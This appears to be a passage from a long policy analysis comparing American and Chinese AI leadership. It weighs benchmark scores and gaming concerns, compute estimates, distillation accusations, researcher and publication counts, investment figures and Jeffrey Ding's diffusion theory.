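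The best evidence against the suspicion comes from AA-Briefcase, a private test that asks models to produce spreadsheets, reports and other documents from thousands of files. Artificial Analysis does not publish the tasks, so K3 cannot have memorised the answers. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 scored 1,543, second only to Fable 5 at 1,574. Panels of three AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, grade the work to reduce any bias towards models from a judge's own family. Any remaining bias of this kind would have worked against K3, since none of the judges is Chinese.

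But a private test only stops developers from training on its exact questions. They can still train a model on similar work, and much of that training makes the model better at the work itself, as training on thousands of spreadsheets makes it better at spreadsheets. K3's results most likely mean that Moonshot concentrated on coding and office work and succeeded. That success may not carry over to hacking or research mathematics.

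Artificial Analysis responded to gaming by raising the share of its index based on private questions or answers from 20 percent in the summer to 60 percent in October. When the index moved to version 5, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Developers of open-weight models may have trained harder for the public tests, but the new tests were also more difficult, which can widen a gap by itself. The change therefore doesn't show how much of the earlier score came from gaming.

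Even the 12-point gap depends on what counts as open. Kimi K3.1 Pro, counted as the best open-weight model, scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best model that people could download scored 32, according to 杨 (2026) in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. With that model as the comparison, the gap was 26 points.

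### Models the public cannot use

RANE noted that the rankings of K3 left out Anthropic's Mythos, which the public could not use. Including it would have moved K3 down a place but changed little else, because scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview at 161 on Epoch's index, only one point above Fable 5. K3's backward-looking lag would not have changed.

The time companies spend using models before release matters more for the lag. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If OpenAI's staff had used GPT-5.3 Codex for as long before its release, the upper estimate of K3's lag would rise from 5.3 months to nearly seven. Moonshot's staff presumably also used K3 before its launch, which would make the correction smaller. scaling01 thinks American companies wait longer because they do more safety testing, and guesses that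 this could add about a month to their lead.

In July scaling01 also guessed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and that nobody would be talking about China catching up if they had released them. Both companies had released these models by early September, and K3 was ninth within two weeks. That fits the guess, although release dates don't show when training finished. If scaling01 was right, K3's third place in July partly reflected when its rivals chose to release their models.

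### One ability or several?

Models rank differently on different tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests but lost by a clear margin on hacking, programming and puzzles. K3 came first at building web pages but failed every time at the hardest step of hacking. If AI capability were a single quantity, any large and fair set of tests would put models in the same order, apart from chance. Results like these suggest instead that models have several abilities that can improve separately, or that developers trained for some tests and not others. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

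Researchers have tried to count the abilities with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. The ADeLe Team, which favours a different approach, points out that these studies disagree. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), Ilić found one the same year, and Burnham at Epoch AI found two in 2025.

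The ADeLe Team attributes findings of few factors to the choice of models and tests. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if the models differ in it. If every model in a sample can spell, spelling will not appear as a factor, but it might if the researcher added older models that cannot. A sample of mostly mathematics and reasoning tests, such as Burnham's, is also unlikely to reveal abilities that those tests do not use. The number of factors therefore depends partly on the sample, and a study that finds only one does not show that only one exists.

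ADeLe starts with a list of 18 capabilities, including attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. A rubric rates the level of each capability that a task demands. The researchers then record how often a model succeeds at each level and use the resulting profile to predict its success on other tasks. In tests on 15 models, the accuracy of these predictions for new kinds of tasks was between 0.73 and 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is useful, but the models were from the generation of GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, and the team is asking for help with an updated version.

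The ADeLe Team used the same rubric to compare the capabilities that the makers of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with those that the tasks demanded. The overlap was 40 percent at best and zero for nine of them. Some of the mismatch may come from makers describing their tests loosely, but a benchmark's name is still a poor guide to what it adds to an index.

A profile of 18 capabilities doesn't produce a ranking unless one model is ahead on all of them. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a compromise that scores mathematics, software engineering and hacking separately, on a scale comparable to the general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160, but worse on other tests. Epoch rescales each domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so these scores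 cannot show whether models are improving faster at programming than at mathematics. Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks for the hacking score because its general index contained almost no hacking benchmarks. The general index therefore provides little direct evidence about which country's models are better at hacking.

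## Does the actor with the most computing power lead?

Counting chips avoids the argument over which tests to run. Governments can also restrict chips more easily than ideas, so American policy towards China relies heavily on chip restrictions. The amount of compute an actor can use is a good guide to whether it can build frontier models and how much work those models can do, but a poor guide to whose model is best in a given month, because turning chips into a capable model takes several steps and actors differ at each of them.

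### Why more compute makes better models

Training a model takes a huge number of simple calculations, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits an equation that predicts a model's benchmark accuracy from its training FLOP. Developers have acted on this relationship for years. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

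Compute predicts the best result a developer could get, but many get less. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest accuracy attainable from a given compute budget after post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. This maximum was much more predictable than the scores of raw models, with an error of 2.2 percent on models not used to estimate it. A lab with poor data or methods can fall far below it.

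Extra compute also brings smaller gains on an ordinary benchmark as scores approach the maximum, which helps models with less compute catch up. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) calculates that the leaders' advantage lasts longer on tasks with many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 80 percent of the time and another 70 percent. On a task that needs ten correct steps, the first succeeds 10.7 percent of the time and the second 2.8 percent. The first model succeeds nearly four times as often, but a benchmark of short questions would hide most of that difference.

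### Owned, hosted, rented and used

According to the newest national estimates, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and multiplying by the number of chips.

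The size of a lead in computing power depends on the unit. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million, a ratio of about four to one. In H100 equivalents (H100e), it is 23 million to 880,000, or about 26 to one, because Nvidia's chips are much faster. H100e is also an imperfect unit, because peak speed leaves out memory and software. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

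China's share of computing power is uncertain partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The same report implies that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own factories. Of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide, China's share is therefore 6 percent without the smuggled chips and 9 percent with them, with an interval from 7 to 14 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's data on chip owners but measures in gigawatts and gets 11 percent. This unit raises China's share because its chips need more electricity for the same work.

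Among companies, the owners and users of compute are often different. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies like these. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025.

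| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Google owned more compute than anybody else, but its AI lab, DeepMind, probably used slightly less than OpenAI did. Google rents out much of its compute and uses some of the rest for search and advertising. The uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that DeepMind could easily have used more. These estimates also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

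A company can also use chips that it doesn't own or that are in another country. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100e, and agreed in 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic. The White House accuses Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad, and The Next Web reports that Moonshot accessed them through Thailand. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent compute in foreign data centres, subject to some restrictions. A count of chips inside China misses any compute that Chinese companies use abroad, and so does Epoch's smuggling estimate.

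### From chips to a frontier model

A country's stock of chips is a gross total, like its GDP, and most of it never goes into training frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, only 12 to 16 million were in operation, because installation takes months. The five developers in the table probably used less than half of the compute in operation. The rest went to other companies' models, recommender systems for social media, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

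Chips also need electricity, and slower chips need more of it for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. OpenAI's fleet, with 1.9 gigawatts, has about 920 per megawatt. China has enough generating capacity to make up the difference, but it is short of chips, especially the fast memory inside them. The United States may eventually have the opposite problem. According to a comment in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, partly because American developers will run short of power.

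No developer gets a chip's full rated speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips do useful training work at 15 to 35 percent of their rated speed, and at less during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented, so these chips probably do worse than their ratings suggest.

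Developers divide their compute between serving customers and research. OpenAI split it roughly evenly in 2025. Most of its research compute spending goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6 percent of that spending in 2024. These figures suggest that only around 5 percent of OpenAI's compute directly produces the models that people compare.

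Two invented countries show how much these steps can change a comparison. In the table below, "use" means the share of chips that are installed, powered and busy.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100 units | 20 units |
| In use | 60% (60 units) | 70% (14 units) |
| Share of that for frontier training | 15% (9 units) | 40% (5.6 units) |
| Frontier labs | 6 | 2 |
| Training compute per lab | 1.5 units | 2.8 units |

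A has five times as many chips as B but only 1.6 times as much compute in frontier training, and each of B's labs has almost twice as much training compute as each of A's. This last comparison assumes that A's labs share compute equally. If A's largest lab had half of the 9 units, it would train with 4.5 units, well ahead of either lab in B.

American labs' lead shrinks after these steps but remains large. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 35 times the $141 million that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent in the year to September 2025. But MiniMax put 22.6 percent of its money into final training runs, so those runs cost about $32 million against OpenAI's $480 million, a ratio of 15 to one. Without MiniMax's video models, which have no close equivalent in most rankings, the ratio for final runs is about 28 to one. American labs also keep their advantage even though their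 compute is divided among many companies. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and its Chinese rival Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### Labs that came close with less

The last step is algorithmic efficiency, which means getting the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about fivefold a year, with a 95 percent interval from twofold to tenfold. The estimate varies with the family of models used, and for one family the interval extends down to no improvement.

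The rate at which methods improve helps explain how a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can be only months behind. Suppose both labs always have the same methods, and the follower always trains with a tenth of the leader's compute. The leader's training compute grows about fourfold a year, and better methods have the same effect as another fivefold increase, so a year of progress is equivalent to about 20 times the compute. The follower would then be about nine months behind, or seven to 13 months if the yearly gain from methods is anywhere between tenfold and twofold. Epoch and CAISI measured Chinese lags of seven and eight months, which is roughly what a tenfold compute gap would produce, so those lags don't by themselves show that compute has stopped mattering.

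DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known case of a model coming close to the leaders with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, took ten times as much. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, reports that the gap between the US and China on Epoch's capabilities index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three when R1 came out, then widened to about nine by November 2025. R1 arrived soon after a new training method had produced unusually large gains, and several other labs copied that method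 within months. A follower can come very close at such a moment, then fall further behind once the leaders apply the method with more compute.

Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips rented from Alibaba. If they were H200s, as The Next Web's account says and Alibaba denies, they amount to about 20,000 H100 equivalents, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic's total includes computing power for experiments and serving customers, and Moonshot had other chips. Alibaba is a fairer comparison. It invested in Moonshot and supplied the chips, and K3 now outperforms Alibaba's own Qwen models.

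The ranking of the American labs doesn't closely match their compute either. DeepMind probably used more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in early September 2026 Google's best model ranked well below Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic may have overtaken DeepMind in compute by then, since it reportedly spent twice as much on compute in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first.

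### Copying from stronger models

A follower can train its model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Counting only the follower's chips then understates the compute behind its model, because the leader's compute helped produce those outputs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its data for this reason. Distillation is a legitimate technique that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from distilling American models without permission.

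Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had been used in Moonshot's K3, and that researchers disagreed over whether the release dates left Moonshot enough time to use them. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation in September.

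Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), make the strongest version of the charge in a joint cybersecurity advisory, calling distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. Some of the advisory's details are weak. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after the original R1, so only later versions could have used it.

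The number of exchanges does not track the quality of the models. SCSP collects Anthropic's figures, which nobody outside the company has verified: at least 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Alibaba had more than eight times as many exchanges as Moonshot but a weaker model. The counts cover different periods and only one American company, so they don't show how much each lab gained, but they make it hard to believe that copying alone decides who is ahead in China.

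Epoch AI has only patchy evidence on how much compute distillation saves. Distilling R1 into smaller models cut the pre-training compute they needed several-fold for one science benchmark and by orders of magnitude for a mathematics benchmark. Epoch guesses that the saving across a broad set of skills is several-fold, which is less than the tenfold saving that would close the gap. On the arithmetic above, a fourfold saving would shrink a tenfold handicap to 2.5-fold and the lag to under four months. The measured lags are about twice as long, so either the saving is usually smaller or the Chinese labs' handicap is greater than tenfold, as the comparison of OpenAI with MiniMax suggests.

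Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks that distillation helps but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, which would continue without it. Part of the reason is that a model learns long tasks largely through its own trial and error, which requires the lab to supply compute. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, writes that the best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so a lab can distil without using Claude or GPT. The agencies' claim and Beren's would predict clearly different outcomes if American companies stopped releasing their best models. Until then, nobody can say how far a Chinese lab would get on its own compute.

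### Export controls as a test

The American restrictions on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022, look like a test of how much compute matters. The capability gap between the two countries shrank by more than 20 points on Epoch's index between September 2023 and January 2025, though it should have widened if compute alone determined capability.

The export controls are an imperfect test, though, because China still obtained AI chips. DeepSeek had H800s, which complied with the controls, and by April 2025 Chinese buyers had imported around 220,000 H100-equivalents of another compliant chip, the H20. Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total. We also can't observe how Chinese labs would have done without the controls, which may have slowed them considerably even if the gap narrowed.

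Analysts disagree mostly about when China will stop needing foreign chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little evidence that export controls create a lasting gap, and expects Chinese chipmakers to catch up in time. Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade, and estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made memory. Both could be right if China catches up after this decade. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That many chips would increase China's end-2025 total of roughly 1.9 million H100 equivalents to about 2.6 times that amount.

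### Copies and experiments

Defenders of compute as a metric can accept that a lab with less compute sometimes matches the best model. They reply that training one good model is a small part of what compute is used for.

A lab needs compute to find out which ideas work. Although MiniMax and Z.ai could learn a great deal from the leaders, they still used 77 and 88 percent of their research compute on work other than final training runs. A lab with more compute can try more ideas and try them at full scale, where some of them help most. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Epoch also points out that the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, though necessity may make labs with less compute more inventive.

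Compute also limits how many copies of a finished model can work at the same time. Suppose two labs have equally good models, but one has 500,000 chips to run them on and the other has 50,000. They would tie on any benchmark, but the first could run ten times as many agents to write software or look for security flaws. If the second lab's model needed a quarter as much compute per copy, the first lab's advantage would fall to 2.5 to one. Moonshot designed K3 to save compute in this way. According to SemiAnalysis, the model activates only about 16 of the 896 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", that it can select from.

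The number of copies of a model that a lab can run matters more as AI models do more of the research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the resulting speed-up in research was noticeable at most, but expected it to become much larger within a few years. A lab with ten times the compute could then run ten times as many AI researchers on its next model, and the gap in capability could widen even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. Releasing K3's weights lets anyone with enough chips run it, but the number of copies that Moonshot can assign to building K3's successor still depends on Moonshot's own chips.

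## Do researchers, papers and spending show who leads?

Besides chips, people most often count researchers and money as inputs to AI research, and papers, patents and models as outputs. Which country leads depends on the count. In Stanford HAI's 2026 report, China is ahead in publications, citations and patents, and the United States is ahead in notable models and private investment. These counts show fairly well where research takes place, but they are weak evidence of whose models are best, because only a small part of what they count comes from the teams that build frontier models.

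### Sorting the same researchers in different ways

Most studies of AI talent sample researchers with papers at NeurIPS, because the conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions. The newest is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, from September 2026. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of them. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the data came from the career histories authors enter on the conference's submission site.

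Ma and Yang sort authors by origin (the country where they took their first degree) and by workplace, and compare the two to see who moved.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| First degree, 2025 | 13% | 57% |
| Workplace, 2025 | 34% | 41% |
| Workplace, 2022 | 46% | 27% |
| Authors with a first degree from the country who work there, 2025 | 89% | 69% |
| Net gain or loss of authors, 2025 | +2,145 | −1,729 |

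China leads the United States by more than four to one in where researchers earned their first degrees. It leads by much less in where they work, and three years earlier it was well behind on that measure. The United States leads in keeping its own graduates and attracting those from other countries. Its net gain of 2,145 researchers covers moves over whole careers, some of them decades old, because it is close to the difference between the number who work in the United States (34 percent of about 10,300 authors, or about 3,500) and the number with American first degrees (13 percent, or about 1,300). For recent moves, Stanford HAI uses a different data set, which leaves out researchers in China. Its rolling average of net arrivals in the United States fell from 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025.

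China also leads in training, producing more bachelor's and PhD graduates in AI-relevant fields than the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). Nearly half of the PhD graduates counted for the United States are not US citizens, so some may build their careers elsewhere.

Which country leads also depends on how narrowly the analyst defines top researchers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treated authors at the 2022 conference as roughly the top 20 percent of researchers, and 47 percent of them came from China. It also identified a top 2 percent. MIT Technology Review (2024) gives figures of 28 percent from the United States and 26 percent from China, apparently for that smaller group.

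Counts of authors at the same conference differ by a few percentage points. The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers from 2025 and found that 37 percent of authors were at Chinese organisations and 32 percent at American ones. That is a Chinese lead of five points, compared with seven in Carnegie's count. For 2022, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) puts the American share at 42 percent, and Carnegie puts it at 46. China's present lead is not much larger than these discrepancies, but the swing since 2022 is much larger.

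### Researchers the counts miss

The Economist gives two reasons why NeurIPS data may overstate China's position. Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive labs that publish little. A researcher who builds a frontier model but publishes nothing is not counted. Suppose two countries each have 100 authors, and labs in one of them stop 20 from publishing. That country's share falls from 50 percent to 44, even though its researchers are the same people with the same skills. Google was the top institution in Carnegie's 2022 ranking, but by 2025 Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST held the first three places. Google may have fallen behind them in talent, or it may have published less.

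Wider counts depend more on who qualifies as a researcher. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese account of a Washington Post article. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 "top" AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than 15 times as many. Stanford's figure includes people who contributed patents, data sets or models, and its source has no figure for China. Digital Science's Chinese total also includes many beginners, since 47 percent are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West.

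### Papers, patents and notable models

Stanford HAI's counts of research output point in different directions even when they cover the same kind of work.

| Count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Citations to AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| Citations to AI patents, 2010 to 2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% |
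| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |

China leads in publications by about ten percentage points, but Stanford could not assign a country to 39 percent of the papers. Stanford's count also covers only English-language work, which probably understates China's share. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts that share at 35.9 percent in 2025, twice Stanford's figure for the year before. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives China 23.2 percent of publications and 69.7 percent of patents. Those figures differ from the ones in Stanford's 2026 report and may come from an earlier year.

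The United States still has more of the 100 most-cited AI papers than China, but its number fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024 while China's rose from 33 to 41. Stanford lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the papers. If fewer than ten of those also have authors in mainland China, counting Hong Kong as part of China would put China first.

The United States has 12 percent of AI patent grants but 52 percent of citations, partly because the two figures cover different periods. The grants are from 2024, while the citations go back to 2010, when American patents made up a much larger share of the total. It is fairer to compare patents at the same age. After ten years, about 19 percent of American AI patents have no citations, against 44 percent of Chinese ones. That suggests a real difference in influence, although inventors mostly cite patents from their own country and citation habits vary.

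The notable-model count comes closest to what people mean by leading in AI, but it depends on Epoch AI's judgment of which models are notable, and it counts them all equally. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025, Anthropic seven and Moonshot three. Yet by the summer of 2026, Anthropic and Moonshot both had better models than Alibaba.

### What $285.9 billion leaves out

Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. It counts financing events, such as venture capital rounds, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The Next Web's headline described the ratio as China "spending 23 times less", but the figures measure money that companies have raised, which they may spend over several years.

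The definition also leaves out what established companies spend from their own revenue, which is how Google and Alibaba pay for much of their AI work. South Korea shows how much this omission can matter. It attracted $1.8 billion of private investment in 2025, less than a third of Britain's $5.9 billion, yet it produced five notable models to Britain's one. Four of the five came from LG, an industrial conglomerate that doesn't need venture capital to run a research lab.

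Private investment figures also leave out a large amount of state money. Chinese government guidance funds, which the state sets up to earn returns and pursue its priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of $7.7 billion a year. Adding that average to China's 2025 figure would cut the American lead from 23:1 to about 14:1. The change is greater over the longer run. Private investment since 2013 comes to $757 billion in the United States and $132 billion in China, a ratio of 5.7:1. The ratio falls to about 2.5:1 if China's total includes the guidance funds and the American total includes the $20.4 billion of public contracts and grants that Stanford HAI counts. This is a rough estimate, since the periods don't match and some guidance funds may have invested alongside private money that the private investment totals already include.

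By any of these calculations, the United States has invested more. But investment is an input, like the military budgets in the old power indices, and a dollar hires more engineers in Beijing than in San Francisco. Investment also partly reflects opinion, because investors fund the companies they already expect to lead.

### Small teams and travelling ideas

In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Only 31 of them appear on all seven. Even if all 31 were in Carnegie's sample, they would make up 0.3 percent of it, so a country could gain or lose a team like this without any visible change in its share of talent.

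Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. By headcount the United States did very well, but one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the developer of K3, after a PhD at Carnegie Mellon.

These careers also make it hard to say which country a team belongs to. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* attributes China's frontier AI to "talent that never left the country", with DeepSeek as its first example. Johnston and Zegart traced the affiliations of 271 DeepSeek authors and found that 145, just over half, had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Only ten of the 31 core authors had done so. Another 80 of the 271 had worked or studied in the United States. They were the most cited group,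 and most are now in China.

In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing published ResNet, a way of training much deeper neural networks. The paper is the most cited of the century, according to a count by *Nature* reported by 凤凰网, and its central idea is now in nearly every generative AI model. Kaiming He has since moved to MIT and Google DeepMind. The paper counts as Chinese by the lab's location and American by Microsoft's headquarters. Anyone could read it, so neither country could keep the benefit to itself.

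International co-authorship also blurs national counts. 财新网's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) puts international collaboration in AI papers at 29.9 percent. Stanford counts a paper once for every country with an author on it, so the ten places in its chart of the 100 most-cited papers have 155 credits in total.

### When a count becomes a target

A statistic that tracks something well tends to stop doing so once people have a reason to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. A scientist who needs three papers for promotion can split one good result into three, which adds nothing to knowledge. An employer that pays a bonus for each patent will get more patents, and probably weaker ones. A company that wants a higher count of notable models can release more versions of the same one.

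China's promotion rules reward the same papers that the talent trackers count. This could explain some of China's lead at NeurIPS, but the number of papers doesn't show how much. Part of the rise is surely genuine, because reviewers still rejected about three quarters of submissions in 2025, and China has also gained in the most-cited papers, a measure that is harder to inflate than the number of publications.

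The "elite" group has also become much less exclusive. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and about four times as many in 2025, at a similar acceptance rate. A country's share of the group that Carnegie compares to the "Navy Seals" therefore describes a broader population in 2025 than it did in 2019.

### Do the counts predict better models?

Carnegie calls the contest between models "essentially a proxy competition for talent". One could test this by recording each developer's staff, papers and compute in one year, then checking whether staff and papers, added to compute, improve a forecast of its models' scores a year or two later. Stanford's national figures allow only a cruder check, in which publications are a poor guide to who produces notable models. India published slightly more AI papers than the United States in 2024 but is not among the seven places Stanford lists as producing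 notable models in 2025. One reason is that papers and models now come from different institutions. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025 and universities on their own produced one, while companies' contribution to the 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024.

Talent is a somewhat better indicator of who leads. China's share of NeurIPS authors rose by 14 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and the American lead on Epoch's capabilities index narrowed over much of that period, as we would expect if talent matters. But Chinese labs also gained from distillation, imported chips and a new training method in those years, and two countries over three years provide too little data to separate these causes.

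Any past link between the number of researchers and AI leadership may also weaken as AI models do more of the research. Suppose country A has 34,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI agents that do the work of another 70,000, while country B has 41,000 researchers and enough chips for agents that do the work of another 10,000. A then has the equivalent of 104,000 researchers to B's 51,000, about twice the research capacity, even though it has fewer human researchers. The 7-to-1 ratio in agent work is close to the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

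This assumes that agents can work without much supervision. If each person can direct agents doing the work of only one more researcher, about half of A's agents have nobody to direct them, and A's advantage falls to 68,000 against 51,000. A would then be short of people, and another thousand researchers would help it more than another thousand agents. A headcount is therefore a poor measure of research capacity unless we also know how many agents a lab can run and how many each researcher can usefully direct. The second number is probably harder to find out, and it is likely to change with each new model.

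## Is wide use of AI a better sign of leadership?

A country can build the best AI models while most of its businesses do little with them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers rise by spreading new technologies through their economies more than by inventing them first. If Ding is right, wide use is a better sign of which country will gain most from AI over the coming decades than chips or papers are. But most adoption figures count the people who have tried AI, whatever they do with it. A lead in the best models could also matter before the technology spreads.

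### Inventing and spreading

Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which are useful in almost every industry and keep improving for a long time. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades. That delay gives other countries time to acquire the invention, so the largest gains go to the country whose firms use it most widely. Ding said on the Sinica Podcast that technological leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on how well technology spreads from it.

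The older view is that countries rise by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. Ding compares the two views across three industrial revolutions.

| Period | A rival's strength | Country that led | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1780 to 1840 | France had an outstanding scientific elite | Britain | Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery |
| About 1870 to 1914 | Germany led the new chemical industry | United States | American firms in many industries adopted machine tools |
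| About 1960 to 2000 | Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips | United States | American firms in many industries adopted computers sooner |

Ding attributes these differences largely to education and training. Spreading a technology takes many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to a brewery or a railway, and a few brilliant engineers can't replace them. American technical colleges trained many mechanical engineers in the late nineteenth century, and American universities set up computer science departments earlier than Japanese universities did. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Ding also credits decentralised systems with helping the United States win the Cold War.

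Ding's example of the opposite is the Soviet Union from 1950 to 1970. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) uses this period to show that measures of innovation can make a country look stronger than it is if it is slow to spread new technology. The paper also cites a study in which research spending and patenting were less closely associated with later productivity growth than measures of how widely a country shared information about new products and processes.

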